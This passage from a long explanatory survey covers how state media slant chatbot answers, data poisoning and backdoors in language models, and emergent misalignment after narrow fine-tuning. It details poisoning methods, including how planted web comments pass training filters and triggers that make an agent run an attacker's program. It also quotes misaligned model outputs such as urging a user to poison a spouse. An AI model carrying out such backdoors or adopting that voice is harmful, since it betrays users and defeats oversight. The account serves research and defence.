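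The pattern held for questions real people had asked. The researchers took 822 prompts that mention Xi Jinping or the Communist Party from a public collection of ChatGPT conversations, and another 130 from Chinese question-and-answer sites. They also found that about half of the requests about Chinese politics in their sample asked ChatGPT to write something, often a school essay or a work document. A slant in the model can therefore end up in text that other people read under a student's or an employee's name. A chatbot also gives a party newspaper's claims in a neutral voice without naming a source, whereas the newspaper's own readers know who publishes it.

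The gap between languages could have other explanations. Chinese speakers may write more warmly about China than English speakers do, whether or not officials supply the words. A model might also infer from the language that its user is probably Chinese and give the answer it predicts a Chinese user would want, a form of sycophancy. Both explanations fit less well with the more favorable answers about North Korea, though those answers don't rule them out. Settling the matter would require retraining a commercial model without the state-coordinated text, which would be extremely expensive and which only the company could do.

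### Press freedom in 37 other countries

If state control of the press affects models through a country's language, the effect should be clearest where most of the language's speakers live in one country. Waight and colleagues studied 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of the world's speakers of their official language, and whose language the models write well enough to test. China was not one of them. The researchers asked four GPT and Claude models 4,941 questions about these countries' leaders and institutions, in English and in the national language, and compared the results with the World Press Freedom Index, an annual ranking by the campaign group Reporters Without Borders.

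The less free a country's press was, the more often the models' answers were more favorable to its government in the national language than in English. For countries with the freest press, the answers differed little between the two languages or were slightly less favorable in the national language.

This result is a correlation and can't show that state media caused the differences, because countries with a controlled press differ from the others in many ways, including how much their citizens write online. But the pattern disappeared when the researchers asked about the United States and China in the same 37 languages, so it isn't just that some languages produce warmer answers about everything. Using Spanish or Chinese instead of English as the point of comparison also left the results mostly unchanged.

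Waight and colleagues accept that the results of each study could have other explanations, so they base their conclusion on all six together. This is reasonable because the studies have different weaknesses. The Llama experiment establishes a cause in an artificial setting, while the audits examine real products whose training the researchers couldn't control. Researchers still don't know how much of the slant in a commercial model comes from state media.

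In *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs* (2026), an article for the politics site Good Authority, the researchers write that they have no evidence that governments deliberately tried to influence chatbots in the past, though they expect attempts in future. Governments control the press mainly to influence people, and the effect on foreign chatbots looks like a by-product. It works much like data poisoning, in which someone plants text on purpose, but it doesn't require that intention. A similar process can be useful. In a smaller study of national vaccine schedules, the team found signs that public health agencies influence models through what they publish.

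A government's influence over a model's developer may well matter more than its influence over the web. The team also compared GPT-4o with R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, using the same language for both. R1's answer was more favourable to China for 99% of the prompts.

### Newer models

Most of the original audits were done between November 2023 and early 2025, and the companies had largely retired those models by the time the article appeared. Waight and colleagues therefore repeated their analyses on newer systems and posted the results on the project's website. Good Authority reports that they used the latest ChatGPT and Claude models and added DeepSeek and Grok. GPT-5.5, then OpenAI's newest model, showed the same relation between press freedom and favourable answers, this time across 38 countries. In the newer models, the correlation between a country's press freedom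 and the pro-government tilt of answers in its own language was −0.89, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relation. Every model tested still answered more favourably about the Chinese government in Chinese than in English.

The newer models also completed far more of the state phrases, but they completed far more ordinary web phrases too. This probably reflects better memory and doesn't show that developers are using more state news. The replication answers the objection that the findings apply only to obsolete systems, but it can't settle the question of cause because the same team repeated the same comparisons.

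### How much of each language's web is state media

Official text is less diluted in smaller languages than in Chinese, because Chinese speakers write an enormous amount online. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (Li, Haider and colleagues, 2026) presents a dataset of 118 million articles from state media in 114 languages. The researchers found the articles in FineWeb, a family of public training sets, by searching for the web addresses of known outlets. The dataset includes independent public broadcasters such as the BBC, so the researchers also recorded whether the government controls each outlet's editorial decisions.

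| Language | State media as a share of all pages | Share of those pages from controlled outlets |
|---|---|---|
| Uyghur | 17.8% | 58.5% |
| Belarusian | 7.8% | 59.9% |
| Norwegian Nynorsk | 7.7% | 0% |
| Serbian (Latin script) | 7.0% | 95.5% |
| Khmer | 6.8% | 85.1% |
| Arabic | 5.3% | 83.3% |

Controlled outlets therefore supply about 10% of all Uyghur pages (0.178 × 0.585) but none of the Nynorsk pages, where the state media are independent. The Uyghur figure includes every government's outlets, so it doesn't measure China's share. For example, the database behind the labels now classifies the American agency that runs Radio Free Asia as controlled.

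For Chinese, the share is 0.2%, far below the 1.64% that Waight and colleagues found. The difference is probably mainly because a search by web address misses official text that other sites have copied. In CulturaX, most of the matching documents were on other sites.

In English the share is also small, between about 0.2% and 0.6% of pages, but controlled outlets supplied 93% of English state-media pages by 2025, up from 39% in 2013. Li and colleagues attribute the latest jump to publishers who blocked the software that collects web pages. Independent outlets did this far more than controlled ones, which are usually free to read and have strong reasons to want readers. These percentages are based on applying 2025 labels to every year, but labels from 2022 give a similar rise, from 33% to 82%. A newspaper that blocks AI companies to protect its work may therefore unintentionally increase controlled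 outlets' share of the news that models learn from.

State media can also affect a model's answers through retrieval, without changing the model's weights. Li and colleagues asked four models 720 questions about 251 disputed territories, in the languages of the countries that claim them. When the models could consult only state media from the country whose language the question was in, their answers moved toward that country's claim. A Russian speaker and a Ukrainian speaker could therefore get opposite answers about Crimea. The effect was strongest when the articles were in English, which governments use to address foreigners.

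Giving the models articles from all the claimants made their answers more consistent across languages. It also made them agree least often with Wikipedia, which the researchers used as the standard of accuracy. Wikipedia is a debatable standard for disputed territories, so the gain in consistency may be the more informative result. The researchers tested GPT-4o and other models of its generation or older, and haven't yet repeated the test on newer ones.

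### Filtering Russian text

A developer can remove state-controlled text before training. The Latvian company Tilde did this for a 30-billion-parameter model that covers 34 European languages, as Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues (2026) explain in *TildeOpen LLM*. They first blocked web addresses on public and custom lists, including those of Russian state outlets under EU sanctions and of the Pravda network, a large group of pro-Russian websites. They regard blocking the sanctioned sites as a legal duty.

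The remaining Russian text contained a lot of anti-Ukrainian and anti-Western material, as one would expect from the Chinese results. The developers therefore sorted this text into 200 groups by which words tend to occur together. They deleted the groups whose keywords concerned geopolitics, history, war or LGBT subjects, which made up about 5% of the Russian documents.

The developers justify going this far by arguing that Russian law punishes the opposing view. Public opposition to the war in Ukraine can bring up to 15 years in prison, so Russian web pages on the subject give a distorted impression of what Russians think. This is a serious problem for any model that learns about people from what they write. The developers left other languages out of this step because, they argue, people who write in them can express a range of views. That is doubtful for some of the languages the model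 covers. According to Li and colleagues, nearly all the state-media pages from Hungary, Serbia and Turkey come from controlled outlets, although these countries also have private media.

Filtering by subject catches copied propaganda that a list of web addresses would miss, but it also removes Russian-language criticism of the war. Bergmanis and colleagues acknowledge that they may have lost social and cultural nuance from sources such as discussion forums. They lacked the resources to train a second model without the filter and compare the two. They also haven't tested the finished model for political bias, partly because suitable tests don't exist for most of its languages, and they warn that it may still produce Russian propaganda. Even if the filter reduced the slant, the model was trained on less Russian-language discussion of the war, so it may understand Russian speakers less well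 when they bring it up.

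## Documents planted in the training data

Governments that control the press seem to have influenced foreign chatbots without trying to. Other people may do so deliberately, by publishing text they hope a developer will collect. Placing text in training data to change what the trained model does is called data poisoning. In experiments, a tiny amount of planted text has been enough to give a model a simple hidden behaviour. Changing a model's opinion on a subject that many other people write about has proved harder, mainly because later training removes most of the effect.

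### Poison with and without a trigger

Many poisoning attacks aim to create a backdoor, a planted behaviour that appears only when a certain trigger is present, such as a rare string of characters. The planted documents pair the trigger with the behaviour so that the model learns to produce the behaviour after the trigger. Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models*, trace the method to a 2017 experiment in image recognition, in which stickers added to training pictures of stop signs made a model misclassify signs that carried them. In a backdoor attack, the attacker creates the confusion, whereas the note on the apple exploited one that CLIP had picked up by accident.

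Fendley and colleagues list several ways to judge an attack, including how often it succeeds, how little data it needs, whether it persists through further training, and whether the model otherwise performs as well as before. A backdoor that leaves other performance unchanged is hard to find, because a tester who doesn't know the trigger sees only normal behaviour.

Planted documents can also work without a trigger. If they train a model to say that a safe vaccine is dangerous, anyone who asks about the vaccine may get that false answer. This reaches more users than a backdoor does, but testers are more likely to notice it if they think to ask about that vaccine.

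### Why 250 documents were enough

Researchers used to describe the amount of poison as a percentage of the training data. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested whether an attack's success depends on that percentage. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and scattered 100, 250 or 500 planted documents at random through each model's training data. In the main runs, each model trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, so the largest trained on more than 20 times as much ordinary text as the smallest. The planted documents were meant to make a model write gibberish after a trigger phrase and write normally otherwise.

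To measure gibberish, the researchers used perplexity, which is based on the usual training error:

perplexity = e^(average of −ln *p*)

where *p* is the probability of each token in the text. If every token had a probability of 1/20, the perplexity would be 20. Random strings score far higher than ordinary prose because each token is so improbable. The researchers compared each model's output with and without the trigger and counted a rise of more than 50 as a success. With 250 planted documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size. With 100, the attack failed.

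The planted documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained 420,000 tokens. That is 0.0035% of the 12 billion tokens used for the smallest model and 0.00016% of the 260 billion used for the largest. The attack worked just as well on the largest model, even though the percentage was more than 20 times smaller.

This changes who could plausibly carry out such an attack. If an attacker needed 0.1% of the data, they would have to plant 260 million tokens to attack a model trained on 260 billion, or about 155,000 documents of the same length, and the number would grow with the training set. If 250 documents are enough at any size, a larger training set offers no protection, and it may even make an attack easier because the developer collects text from more places.

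The pattern also held for behaviours other than gibberish. Souly and colleagues taught a partly trained 6.9-billion-parameter model to switch from English to German after a trigger, and the number of planted examples again mattered much more than their share of the data. The same was true when they used fine-tuning to plant compliance with harmful requests. Increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to how many planted examples an attacker needed.

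None of this shows that 250 documents can change a model's opinions. Each of these behaviours depended on a trigger that ordinary text hardly ever contains, so almost everything the model learned about the trigger came from the attacker. An opinion should be harder to plant than a response to a meaningless phrase. To use invented numbers, if someone planted 250 documents praising a car maker and the training set already contained 100,000 others about its cars, the planted ones would be about 0.25% of what the model read on the subject.

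Souly and colleagues also didn't test whether their pretraining backdoors would survive realistic post-training. When they kept training the language-switching model on clean text, the backdoor slowly weakened. Anthropic, which took part in the research, limits the finding to "simple backdoors designed to trigger low-stakes behaviors".

### From a web page to a training set

The researchers in these experiments inserted the documents directly, but an outsider has to publish them and hope they end up in the training data. Earlier research on how this could happen concentrated on Wikipedia, which makes up only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, a recent public training set. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) examines public comments, which let people add text to ordinary pages they don't own.

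A planted comment has to pass three stages. The page must accept comments, the software that turns web pages into plain text must keep the comment, and the whole page must then pass the developer's filters. If each probability assumes success at the stages before it, the chance of getting through all three is their product:

P(included) = 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%

The first number comes from a scan of 181,857 pages in the Common Crawl archive, which found comment sections on 3.4% of them. To measure the other two, the researchers replaced real comments in archived pages with short planted questions and answers, then ran the pages through the public software used for Dolma 3. The 0.055 comes from multiplying the pass rates of three filters. Rules on things like length and repetition passed 28.8% of pages, a test for English passed 40.4% of those, and a quality classifier passed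 47.1% of the pages that were left.

To get *n* planted pages into the training set, an attacker needs about *n*/P attempts. For 250 pages, that is 250/0.0013, or roughly 190,000.

| Stage | Share that passes | Pages left |
|---|---|---|
| Pages tried | | 190,000 |
| Page has comments | 3.4% | about 6,500 |
| Software keeps the comment | 71.9% | about 4,600 |
| Page passes the filters | 5.5% | about 250 |

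Graf and colleagues give a range of 100,000 to a million attempts, which they consider feasible for automated commenting. They posted nothing on real websites, to avoid harming anyone, so they couldn't measure how many comments a site's spam protection would block. They acknowledge this may make the first number too high. Companies that don't publish their filters may also remove more or less than Dolma 3 does.

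The figure of 190,000 also combines two different kinds of text. The 250 documents in the backdoor experiments averaged 1,680 tokens, while the planted comments averaged 37.5 words, so 250 surviving comments would contain only a few percent of the text that Souly and colleagues planted. The comments were also readable English, and a filter for language or quality would be more likely to reject a page of random characters. The estimate shows that comments can reach a training set in useful numbers, but it doesn't show that 190,000 attempts would produce a working backdoor.

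The researchers made the same calculation for automated advertisements, which also place an outsider's text on other people's pages. They found that this route fails at the second stage, because the advertisement usually loads only when a browser runs the page's code, and Common Crawl saves the page without running it.

### Preferences between rival brands

Graf and colleagues then tested whether such comments could change a model's preferences. They wrote short exchanges about three pairs of rival companies, Citroën and Renault, Boeing and Airbus, and Pfizer and Moderna, always favouring the first in each pair. They added these exchanges to the pretraining data of models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters. They then applied instruction tuning, a form of fine-tuning that teaches a model to answer requests.

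The test used pairs of new sentences that were identical except that the company names were swapped. The researchers recorded how often the model gave the higher probability to the version that praised the company favoured in the planted text. An impartial model would do so about half the time. In the largest model, planted text making up 0.1% of the training tokens raised the figure from 52.5% to 71.5%. After instruction tuning, the model scored only 2.6 points higher than an unpoisoned model that had received the same tuning.

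| Parameters | 0.001% planted: before tuning | 0.001% planted: after tuning | 0.1% planted: before tuning | 0.1% planted: after tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | +3.0 | +1.8 | +18.6 | +7.4 |
| 260 million | +6.5 | +4.2 | +19.6 | +4.9 |
| 1.3 billion | +11.2 | +2.3 | +19.0 | +2.6 |

At the lower dose, the effect before tuning grows with model size. The larger models were trained on more data, so the same percentage gave them more planted text. This fits the finding that the amount of planted text matters more than the percentage. The largest model was trained on about 52 billion tokens, so even 0.001% comes to 520,000 planted tokens.

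Instruction tuning removed most of the preference from the largest model at either dose. The remaining preference was barely larger with a hundred times as much poison, so it is hard to say how much an attacker would gain from a larger campaign. When the planted text was not labelled as a question and answer, the effect in the largest model disappeared after tuning (−0.3 points). A change in probabilities also may not change the answer a user receives. But a two-point shift in a chatbot used by millions of people could affect many purchases, and no individual customer could detect it.

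### What survives later training

An attack on pretraining can affect users only if it survives post-training. The first direct test was Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*. They trained models with up to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them planted, and then applied standard post-training for helpfulness and safety. They tried four attacks:

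- A trigger that made the model write gibberish survived, and in some models it worked on every prompt. It still had a clear effect when only 0.001% of the tokens were planted.
- A trigger that made the model repeat its private instructions also survived, and worked better in larger models.
- A trigger that was meant to switch off the model's refusals didn't survive. The model behaved oddly when it saw the trigger, but it was no more likely to give a harmful answer.
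- False beliefs and product preferences, planted without any trigger, survived to a measurable degree. One poisoned model answered that Texas is smaller than California.

This showed that post-training doesn't reliably remove the effects of poisoning. But the models were trained on only about 5% of the full dataset, and they could only chat. Many current systems are agents that can also edit files and run commands on a user's computer, so a backdoor in one could cause harmful actions as well as bad answers.

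Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, planted an action of this kind. When the trigger appeared, the agent was meant to issue a command that would download and run a program the attacker had chosen. They poisoned only the pretraining data, then put each model through three clean stages: fine-tuning on examples, training on preferred answers, and reinforcement learning on command-line tasks. One of their two triggers was a rare string that the attacker would have to get in front of the agent. The other was a kind of file location that would occur naturally on the target organisation's machines, so an employee could set it off with an ordinary request.

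With 0.1% of the tokens planted, the backdoor survived all three stages.

| Parameters | Naturally occurring trigger | Rare trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

These figures are the share of test requests on which the agent issued the command at least once in 32 tries. If every request carried the same risk, 92.7% would correspond to about an 8% chance on each try, since 1 − (1 − 0.08)³² is about 0.93. Hu and colleagues justify counting a single success in 32 tries on the grounds that an agent in use would meet the trigger many times and the attacker needs to succeed only once. That is reasonable for an attack that takes over a computer.

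Post-training hardly weakened the backdoor with the naturally occurring trigger. In the largest model, it worked on 92.0% of requests after the first stage, 91.3% after the second and 92.7% after the third. The poisoned models did about as well as clean ones on standard ability tests and almost never issued the command without the trigger.

Documents that described the rule in ordinary prose worked much better than imitation conversations in which an assistant followed it. In the largest model, the imitation conversations reached only 3.2% with the naturally occurring trigger. Similarly, in the experiment with the fictional assistant Pangolin, a written description was enough to make the model answer in German. Hu and colleagues suggest that a description teaches the model something false, which later training on tool use doesn't correct.

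Larger models retained planted actions better, but in Graf and colleagues' experiments they retained planted brand preferences less well. The two teams used different models, training and measures, so the results may not conflict. One possible explanation for the difference is that post-training includes many ordinary questions and answers, which could discourage one-sided recommendations, but includes nothing that resembles the trigger. If so, developers can expect post-training to help more against planted opinions than against hidden commands.

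### About half a million tokens

Three of these experiments include conditions with similar amounts of planted text, so their results can be roughly compared. The totals in the second and third rows are the size of the training set multiplied by the share that was planted.

| Experiment | Planted behaviour | Planted tokens | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues, 13 billion parameters | Gibberish after a trigger | 420,000 | Worked reliably; no test after post-training |
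| Graf and colleagues, 1.3 billion parameters | Preference for a brand | 520,000 | +11.2 points, then +2.3 after instruction tuning |
| Hu and colleagues, 4 billion parameters | Harmful command after a rare trigger | 500,000 | 1.4% of requests, in 32 tries, after post-training |

The same amount of text evidently has very different effects on different behaviors. It reliably produced gibberish, but after post-training it affected preferences only slightly and actions only occasionally. The result for actions comes from a single training run with 2,500 short documents. Its exact value means little, because a run with twenty times as much poison scored lower, at only 0.8%. Hu and colleagues didn't test the naturally occurring trigger at such low doses, although at 0.1% it was much more effective than the other trigger.

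### False medical information

A false statement about medicine can hurt people without a trigger or a command. In an experiment published in *Nature Medicine* in January 2025, Alber and colleagues used a language model to write false medical articles and planted them in the Pile, a public training set that includes research papers from the medical database PubMed. According to Futurism's *Poison the AI Well*, they replaced one million of 100 billion training tokens with vaccine misinformation, which took 2,000 articles, and harmful content in the model's output rose by 4.8%.

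That dose is 0.001%, or about twice the amount of planted text in the table above. A rise of 4.8% is modest, but it concerns advice that people may follow without checking. Someone who asks whether to vaccinate a child wants the child to be safe, and a poisoned model can represent that wish correctly and still give an answer that puts the child at risk. NYU Langone, the medical centre where the neurosurgeon Eric Oermann led the work, reports that the usual public tests of medical knowledge did not identify the poisoned models. A hospital that chose a model by its test scores could therefore pick a poisoned one. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II*, a clinical review from 2026, advises hospitals not to use such scores as their main evidence of safety.

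The researchers proposed checking the model's answers instead of its training data. Their system compares medical claims in an answer with a knowledge graph, a database of known relations between drugs, diseases, side effects and the like. In a simulation, it caught 91.9% of harmful statements. That figure doesn't measure false alarms, which also matter because doctors may start to ignore a system that often flags correct advice.

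This approach works however the falsehood got into the model, but it needs an agreed body of facts. Medicine has one for many questions, but none exists for matters of taste, such as whether a Citroën is nicer to drive than a Renault.

Poisoned data can also target one group of users. Abbas, Awad and Tajeddine (2025), in *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?*, paired questions written in African American English with stereotyped, insulting answers in a fine-tuning set. In a small Llama model, poisoning 1% of the examples, about 40 in 4,000, noticeably raised the toxicity of answers to questions in that dialect. Answers to the same questions in standard American English changed comparatively little. Because the trigger is the dialect, people who use it set off the attack by writing normally, and a tester who writes only standard English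 would miss the problem. However, the attack requires access to fine-tuning data, and the experiment doesn't show that web pages could have the same effect.

### Defences and what they miss

Graf and colleagues suggest three changes to how developers process web pages. The first is to treat comments separately from the main text, either by deleting them or by filtering them separately. Current filters mostly judge a whole page at once, so a planted comment can get through if the article is good. Deleting all comments would prevent this, but it would also remove a lot of what ordinary people write about their own wishes and worries. The Latvian developers who filtered Russian text faced a similar trade-off. Deleting comments also would not affect text planted on a page that the attacker owns.

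A developer can also use provenance, meaning information about where a text came from, to give less weight to pages where anyone can post without an account. This makes large anonymous campaigns harder. But a trusted site can still publish dishonest content, as state-controlled newspapers show. This defense also protects speakers of smaller languages less well. Graf and colleagues warn that an attacker could more easily saturate the web in a language with little text, and a developer who needs every page in that language can't discard many.

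Their third suggestion is to compare copies of the same page from successive crawls and treat newly added comments as riskier. This could expose a sudden campaign across thousands of old pages. Most new comments are harmless, so developers can only use the comparison to decide where to look more closely, and it doesn't help with pages that have just appeared. Website owners can help by requiring accounts, limiting how fast people can post and removing repetitive comments, though they have little reason to do so for AI companies' benefit.

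If a small number of documents is enough to poison a model, a filter has to catch nearly all of them. If a filter removes 95% of an attacker's 10,000 documents, the 500 that remain are still twice the number that Souly and colleagues needed. Filters also work best against crude attacks. Some developers have a language model rewrite web text before training, and Graf and colleagues found that this removed the gibberish attack but preserved about two-thirds of planted claims about brands. Zhang and colleagues point out that rules for deleting toxic or low-quality text miss fluent falsehoods and can also remove accounts of marginalised people's lives.

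Zhang and colleagues propose that developers test how vulnerable they are by planting harmless backdoors in their own training data at several doses and checking which ones survive in the finished product. This would show whether the results from small models hold for models as large as the ones people actually use, which outsiders can't afford to train.

For agents, Hu and colleagues see more promise in checking actions before they happen. Whatever the trigger was, the agent has to issue a command, and a separate program can block it, run it in an isolated environment or ask a person to approve it. The clinical review adds that agents and systems that look things up often face a more pressing danger from hostile text they read while working, and checking commands can help with that too. But it can't stop a slanted recommendation, because a poisoned assistant that favours one brand of car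 performs no forbidden action, and a single answer looks the same as honest advice.

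## Narrow fine-tuning that changes a model's whole character

Post-training removes much of what an outsider plants in pretraining data, but it can also cause harm. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned chat models on a few thousand programming answers and found that the models then gave cruel or dangerous advice on subjects unrelated to programming. They called the effect emergent misalignment, and *Nature* later published a fuller version of the study. Betley describes the result as "a totally accidental finding" in Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025).

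### Six thousand insecure programs

Each of the 6,000 training examples paired a request for simple code with an answer containing a weakness that hackers could exploit, and none of the examples mentioned the weakness. Owain Evans founded Truthful AI, the research group behind the study. In his talk *Emergent Misalignment*, he describes the imagined user as a novice who might run the code. After this training, GPT-4o wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time, according to a Spanish news report, laSexta's *Los humanos deberían ser esclavizados por la IA*.

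The researchers then asked the model about other subjects. Quanta Magazine reports that it told a user who was fed up with their husband to poison him, and suggested expired medication as a cure for boredom. When asked for philosophical thoughts, it said AI should enslave humans. On eight selected questions, 20% of its answers were misaligned, compared with almost none of the original GPT-4o's.

That figure is probably too high for open-ended questions in general. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) points out that the researchers chose the eight questions afterwards because the answers were interesting. On the 48 questions they had fixed in advance, the rate was about 6%, which is still high for a product. If each question independently carried that risk, a user who asked ten would have a 46% chance of getting at least one such answer (1 − 0.94¹⁰).

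The most informative result comes from a control in which the researchers kept the insecure answers but changed the requests, so that the user asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as teaching. A model fine-tuned on these examples showed almost no misalignment, and one fine-tuned on secure code showed none. Fine-tuning on insecure code therefore does little harm to the model's character when the user wants the code, and the damage seems to come from examples in which an assistant betrays a user's trust.

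The misaligned model also differed from a jailbroken one, which is trained to comply with harmful requests. It mostly refused such requests, including one for a napalm recipe, but gave malicious answers to innocent questions. It could therefore pass a safety test that only checks for refusals.

The effect was stronger in GPT-4.1 than in GPT-4o. *¿Esclavizar a los humanos?*, a report in the Colombian newspaper El Espectador, says it appeared in up to half of the answers in some experiments. In Science Media Centre's *"Bad behaviour" begets "bad behaviour" in AI*, Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute called the method sound.

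### Which character would write this code?

Evans's explanation fits the persona selection model described earlier. A well-meaning assistant would rarely give a novice unsafe code without a warning, but a malicious one often would. Each training example therefore makes a malicious character slightly more likely.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the model starts with probability 0.999 on a careful assistant and 0.001 on a malicious character. The careful assistant would give a novice unsafe code with probability 0.02, and the malicious character with probability 0.8. By Bayes' rule, each such example multiplies the odds on the malicious character by 0.8/0.02, or 40.

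| Examples seen | Odds, malicious to careful | Probability of the malicious character |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | 0.1% |
| 1 | 0.04 | 3.8% |
| 2 | 1.6 | 62% |
| 3 | 64 | 98% |

If the user asks for unsafe code to use in a class, both characters would supply it with a probability of, say, 0.9. Each example then multiplies the odds by 0.9/0.9, or 1, so the probability of the malicious character stays at 0.1% however many examples there are, which matches the control.

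The calculation oversimplifies in other ways too. Real training takes thousands of examples and produces a model that is malicious only some of the time. The example also leaves out a third possibility, a well-meaning but incompetent programmer. If this character starts at 0.01 and also writes unsafe code with probability 0.8, the malicious character never gets above about 9%, because the incompetent one stays ten times as probable. So Bayes' rule predicts malice only if the model already assigns a high probability to malice as an explanation for bad code.

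Some evidence favours malice over incompetence as the explanation. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned another model on lists of numbers generated by a model they had told to be evil. The lists contained numbers with ugly associations, such as 666, which have nothing to do with poor programming. The fine-tuned model also gave misaligned answers, at least when the researchers phrased their questions like the training prompts. In early work on reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, some fine-tuned models wrote plans to deceive the user. Deceiving people requires some idea of what they believe, so the training seems to have changed how the models used their knowledge of users without erasing it.

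It is also unclear why the malice spreads beyond code, since a model that was malicious only when writing code would fit the training data just as well. Evans suggests that it spreads because every example shows bad behaviour and none rewards good behaviour elsewhere, so nothing in the training preserves the rest of the model's character.

### A villain's voice inside GPT-4o

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) looked for such a character in the model's internal numbers. They began by showing that the effect doesn't depend on code. They fine-tuned GPT-4o separately on incorrect advice in each of eight areas, including health, law and car maintenance, and every set caused broad misalignment. When a user needed money quickly, the model trained on bad car advice proposed robbing a bank. Subtle errors caused slightly more misalignment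 than absurd ones, and they are also harder to spot in a dataset.

The researchers then used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal numbers down into a long list of features, each with its own direction. They proceeded in three steps:

1. Record how active each of 2.1 million features was on a set of test questions, before and after fine-tuning on bad advice, and keep the 1,000 that rose most.
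2. Add each feature's direction to the original GPT-4o while it runs, to see whether it starts to give misaligned answers.
3. Subtract the same directions from the misaligned models, to see whether they improve.

They named the feature with the strongest effect "toxic persona". In ordinary web text, it responds most strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters, including war criminals and fan fiction villains. Adding it made the original model misaligned, and subtracting it made the fine-tuned models behave better. Several other top features concern sarcasm, such as satirical bad advice.

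This is good causal evidence, but it has limits. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) reports that subtraction removed almost all the misalignment from the model trained on insecure code but not from the one trained on bad legal advice, and that steering strong enough to cause misalignment sometimes made answers incoherent. The toxic persona feature also separated misaligned models from aligned ones without error, but the researchers had used some of the same models to find it.

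Results from a different kind of training support the idea that the character was already in the model. The team trained o3-mini, a reasoning model, by reinforcement learning with a grader that scored wrong answers highly. A score conveys far less information than a written example, yet the model became broadly misaligned. Its written reasoning sometimes referred to a "bad boy persona".

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four models with public weights and searched a million web documents for their likely origin. The search repeatedly turned up stories about villains and domination. In December 2025, OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* reported that training on bad advice also weakens a feature associated with the ordinary assistant. Restoring that feature alone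 brought misalignment below 1% in every model tested.

Further training also reversed the effect quickly. Wang and colleagues took the GPT-4o model that had become misaligned after training on 6,000 examples of insecure code, and fine-tuned it on secure code. After 120 examples, only 0.1% of its answers were misaligned. Using a similar amount of correct health advice instead brought the figure to 0.5%, although the advice had nothing to do with code. But some kinds of misbehaviour didn't fully return to normal, and the model retrained on health advice still wrote more insecure code than the one retrained on secure code, so training on an unrelated subject may mostly hide the problem.

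### Failed replications and other explanations

Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the result in GPT-4o but had less success with open models. They fine-tuned 12 of them on secure and insecure code, with two runs each, and counted a model as misaligned only if the version trained on insecure code was significantly worse than the one trained on secure code. Only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, which both have more than 200 billion parameters, met this standard in both runs.

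They also found that the problem usually appears late in training. In one DeepSeek run of 40 steps, the model had learned 93% of the task by step 8 and was still well behaved. In five of the seven runs with misalignment, stopping early avoided it while keeping at least 90% of what the model had learned about the task. They conclude that emergent misalignment is an avoidable product of too much training. Evans, however, reports a gap between the secure and insecure models that is visible very early and grows gradually. The two findings may be compatible, since a small gap can exist before a statistical test detects it. In that case, a model whose training stopped early might still be slightly misaligned.

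Model size alone can't explain the results either. Wang and colleagues cite work by Turner and colleagues (2025) in which models with only 14 billion parameters gave misaligned answers 40% of the time after training on bad advice. Training on insecure code may be a weak way to produce the effect, so that only large models respond to it consistently.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, dispute the persona account. In six open models, including Qwen3.5-27B, they measured how far the model's internal numbers for each of 822 test prompts lay from the average for the training examples before any fine-tuning. After fine-tuning, prompts closer to that average got more evil answers. The rank correlation between distance and how evil the answers were averaged −0.73, compared with almost zero in the original models.

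Their other experiments support this. When they rewrote bad medical advice and similar material as programming tasks with the same content, misalignment was 52.5% lower on average. The internal direction for misalignment in a model trained on medical advice was almost unrelated to the one in a model trained on insecure code, and removing the insecure-code direction from the medical model made the medical model worse. When they only told a model to act evil, distance from the training data made no difference.

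These results count against the idea that fine-tuning replaces the assistant with a single villainous character that answers every question. They count less against the version that Marks and colleagues defend, in which a model has a distribution over characters that the context can shift. This would allow a medical question to bring out more malice in a model trained on bad medical advice, but it also makes the theory harder to refute. Distance predicts where the harm will appear but doesn't explain why bad car advice should lead to bank robbery. Both accounts could be partly right.

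In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) tested eight open models and 13 fine-tuning sets on 3,202 questions about eight behaviours, including deception, discrimination and sycophancy. They left out questions on the subject of the fine-tuning, and compared each model with one trained on good answers to the same prompts. Models with nearly the same overall rate of misbehaviour misbehaved in very different ways, so a user can predict little from a single percentage about which kinds to expect. For instance, Wang and colleagues found that models trained on insecure code were more likely to mention control or violate privacy, while those trained on bad advice more often gave users harmful advice.

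Better pretraining doesn't seem to prevent the problem. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Tice and colleagues varied the text about AI in models' pretraining data. All four models became misaligned after narrow fine-tuning, including the one pretrained on extra descriptions of well-behaved AI.

### Training a model to share someone's values

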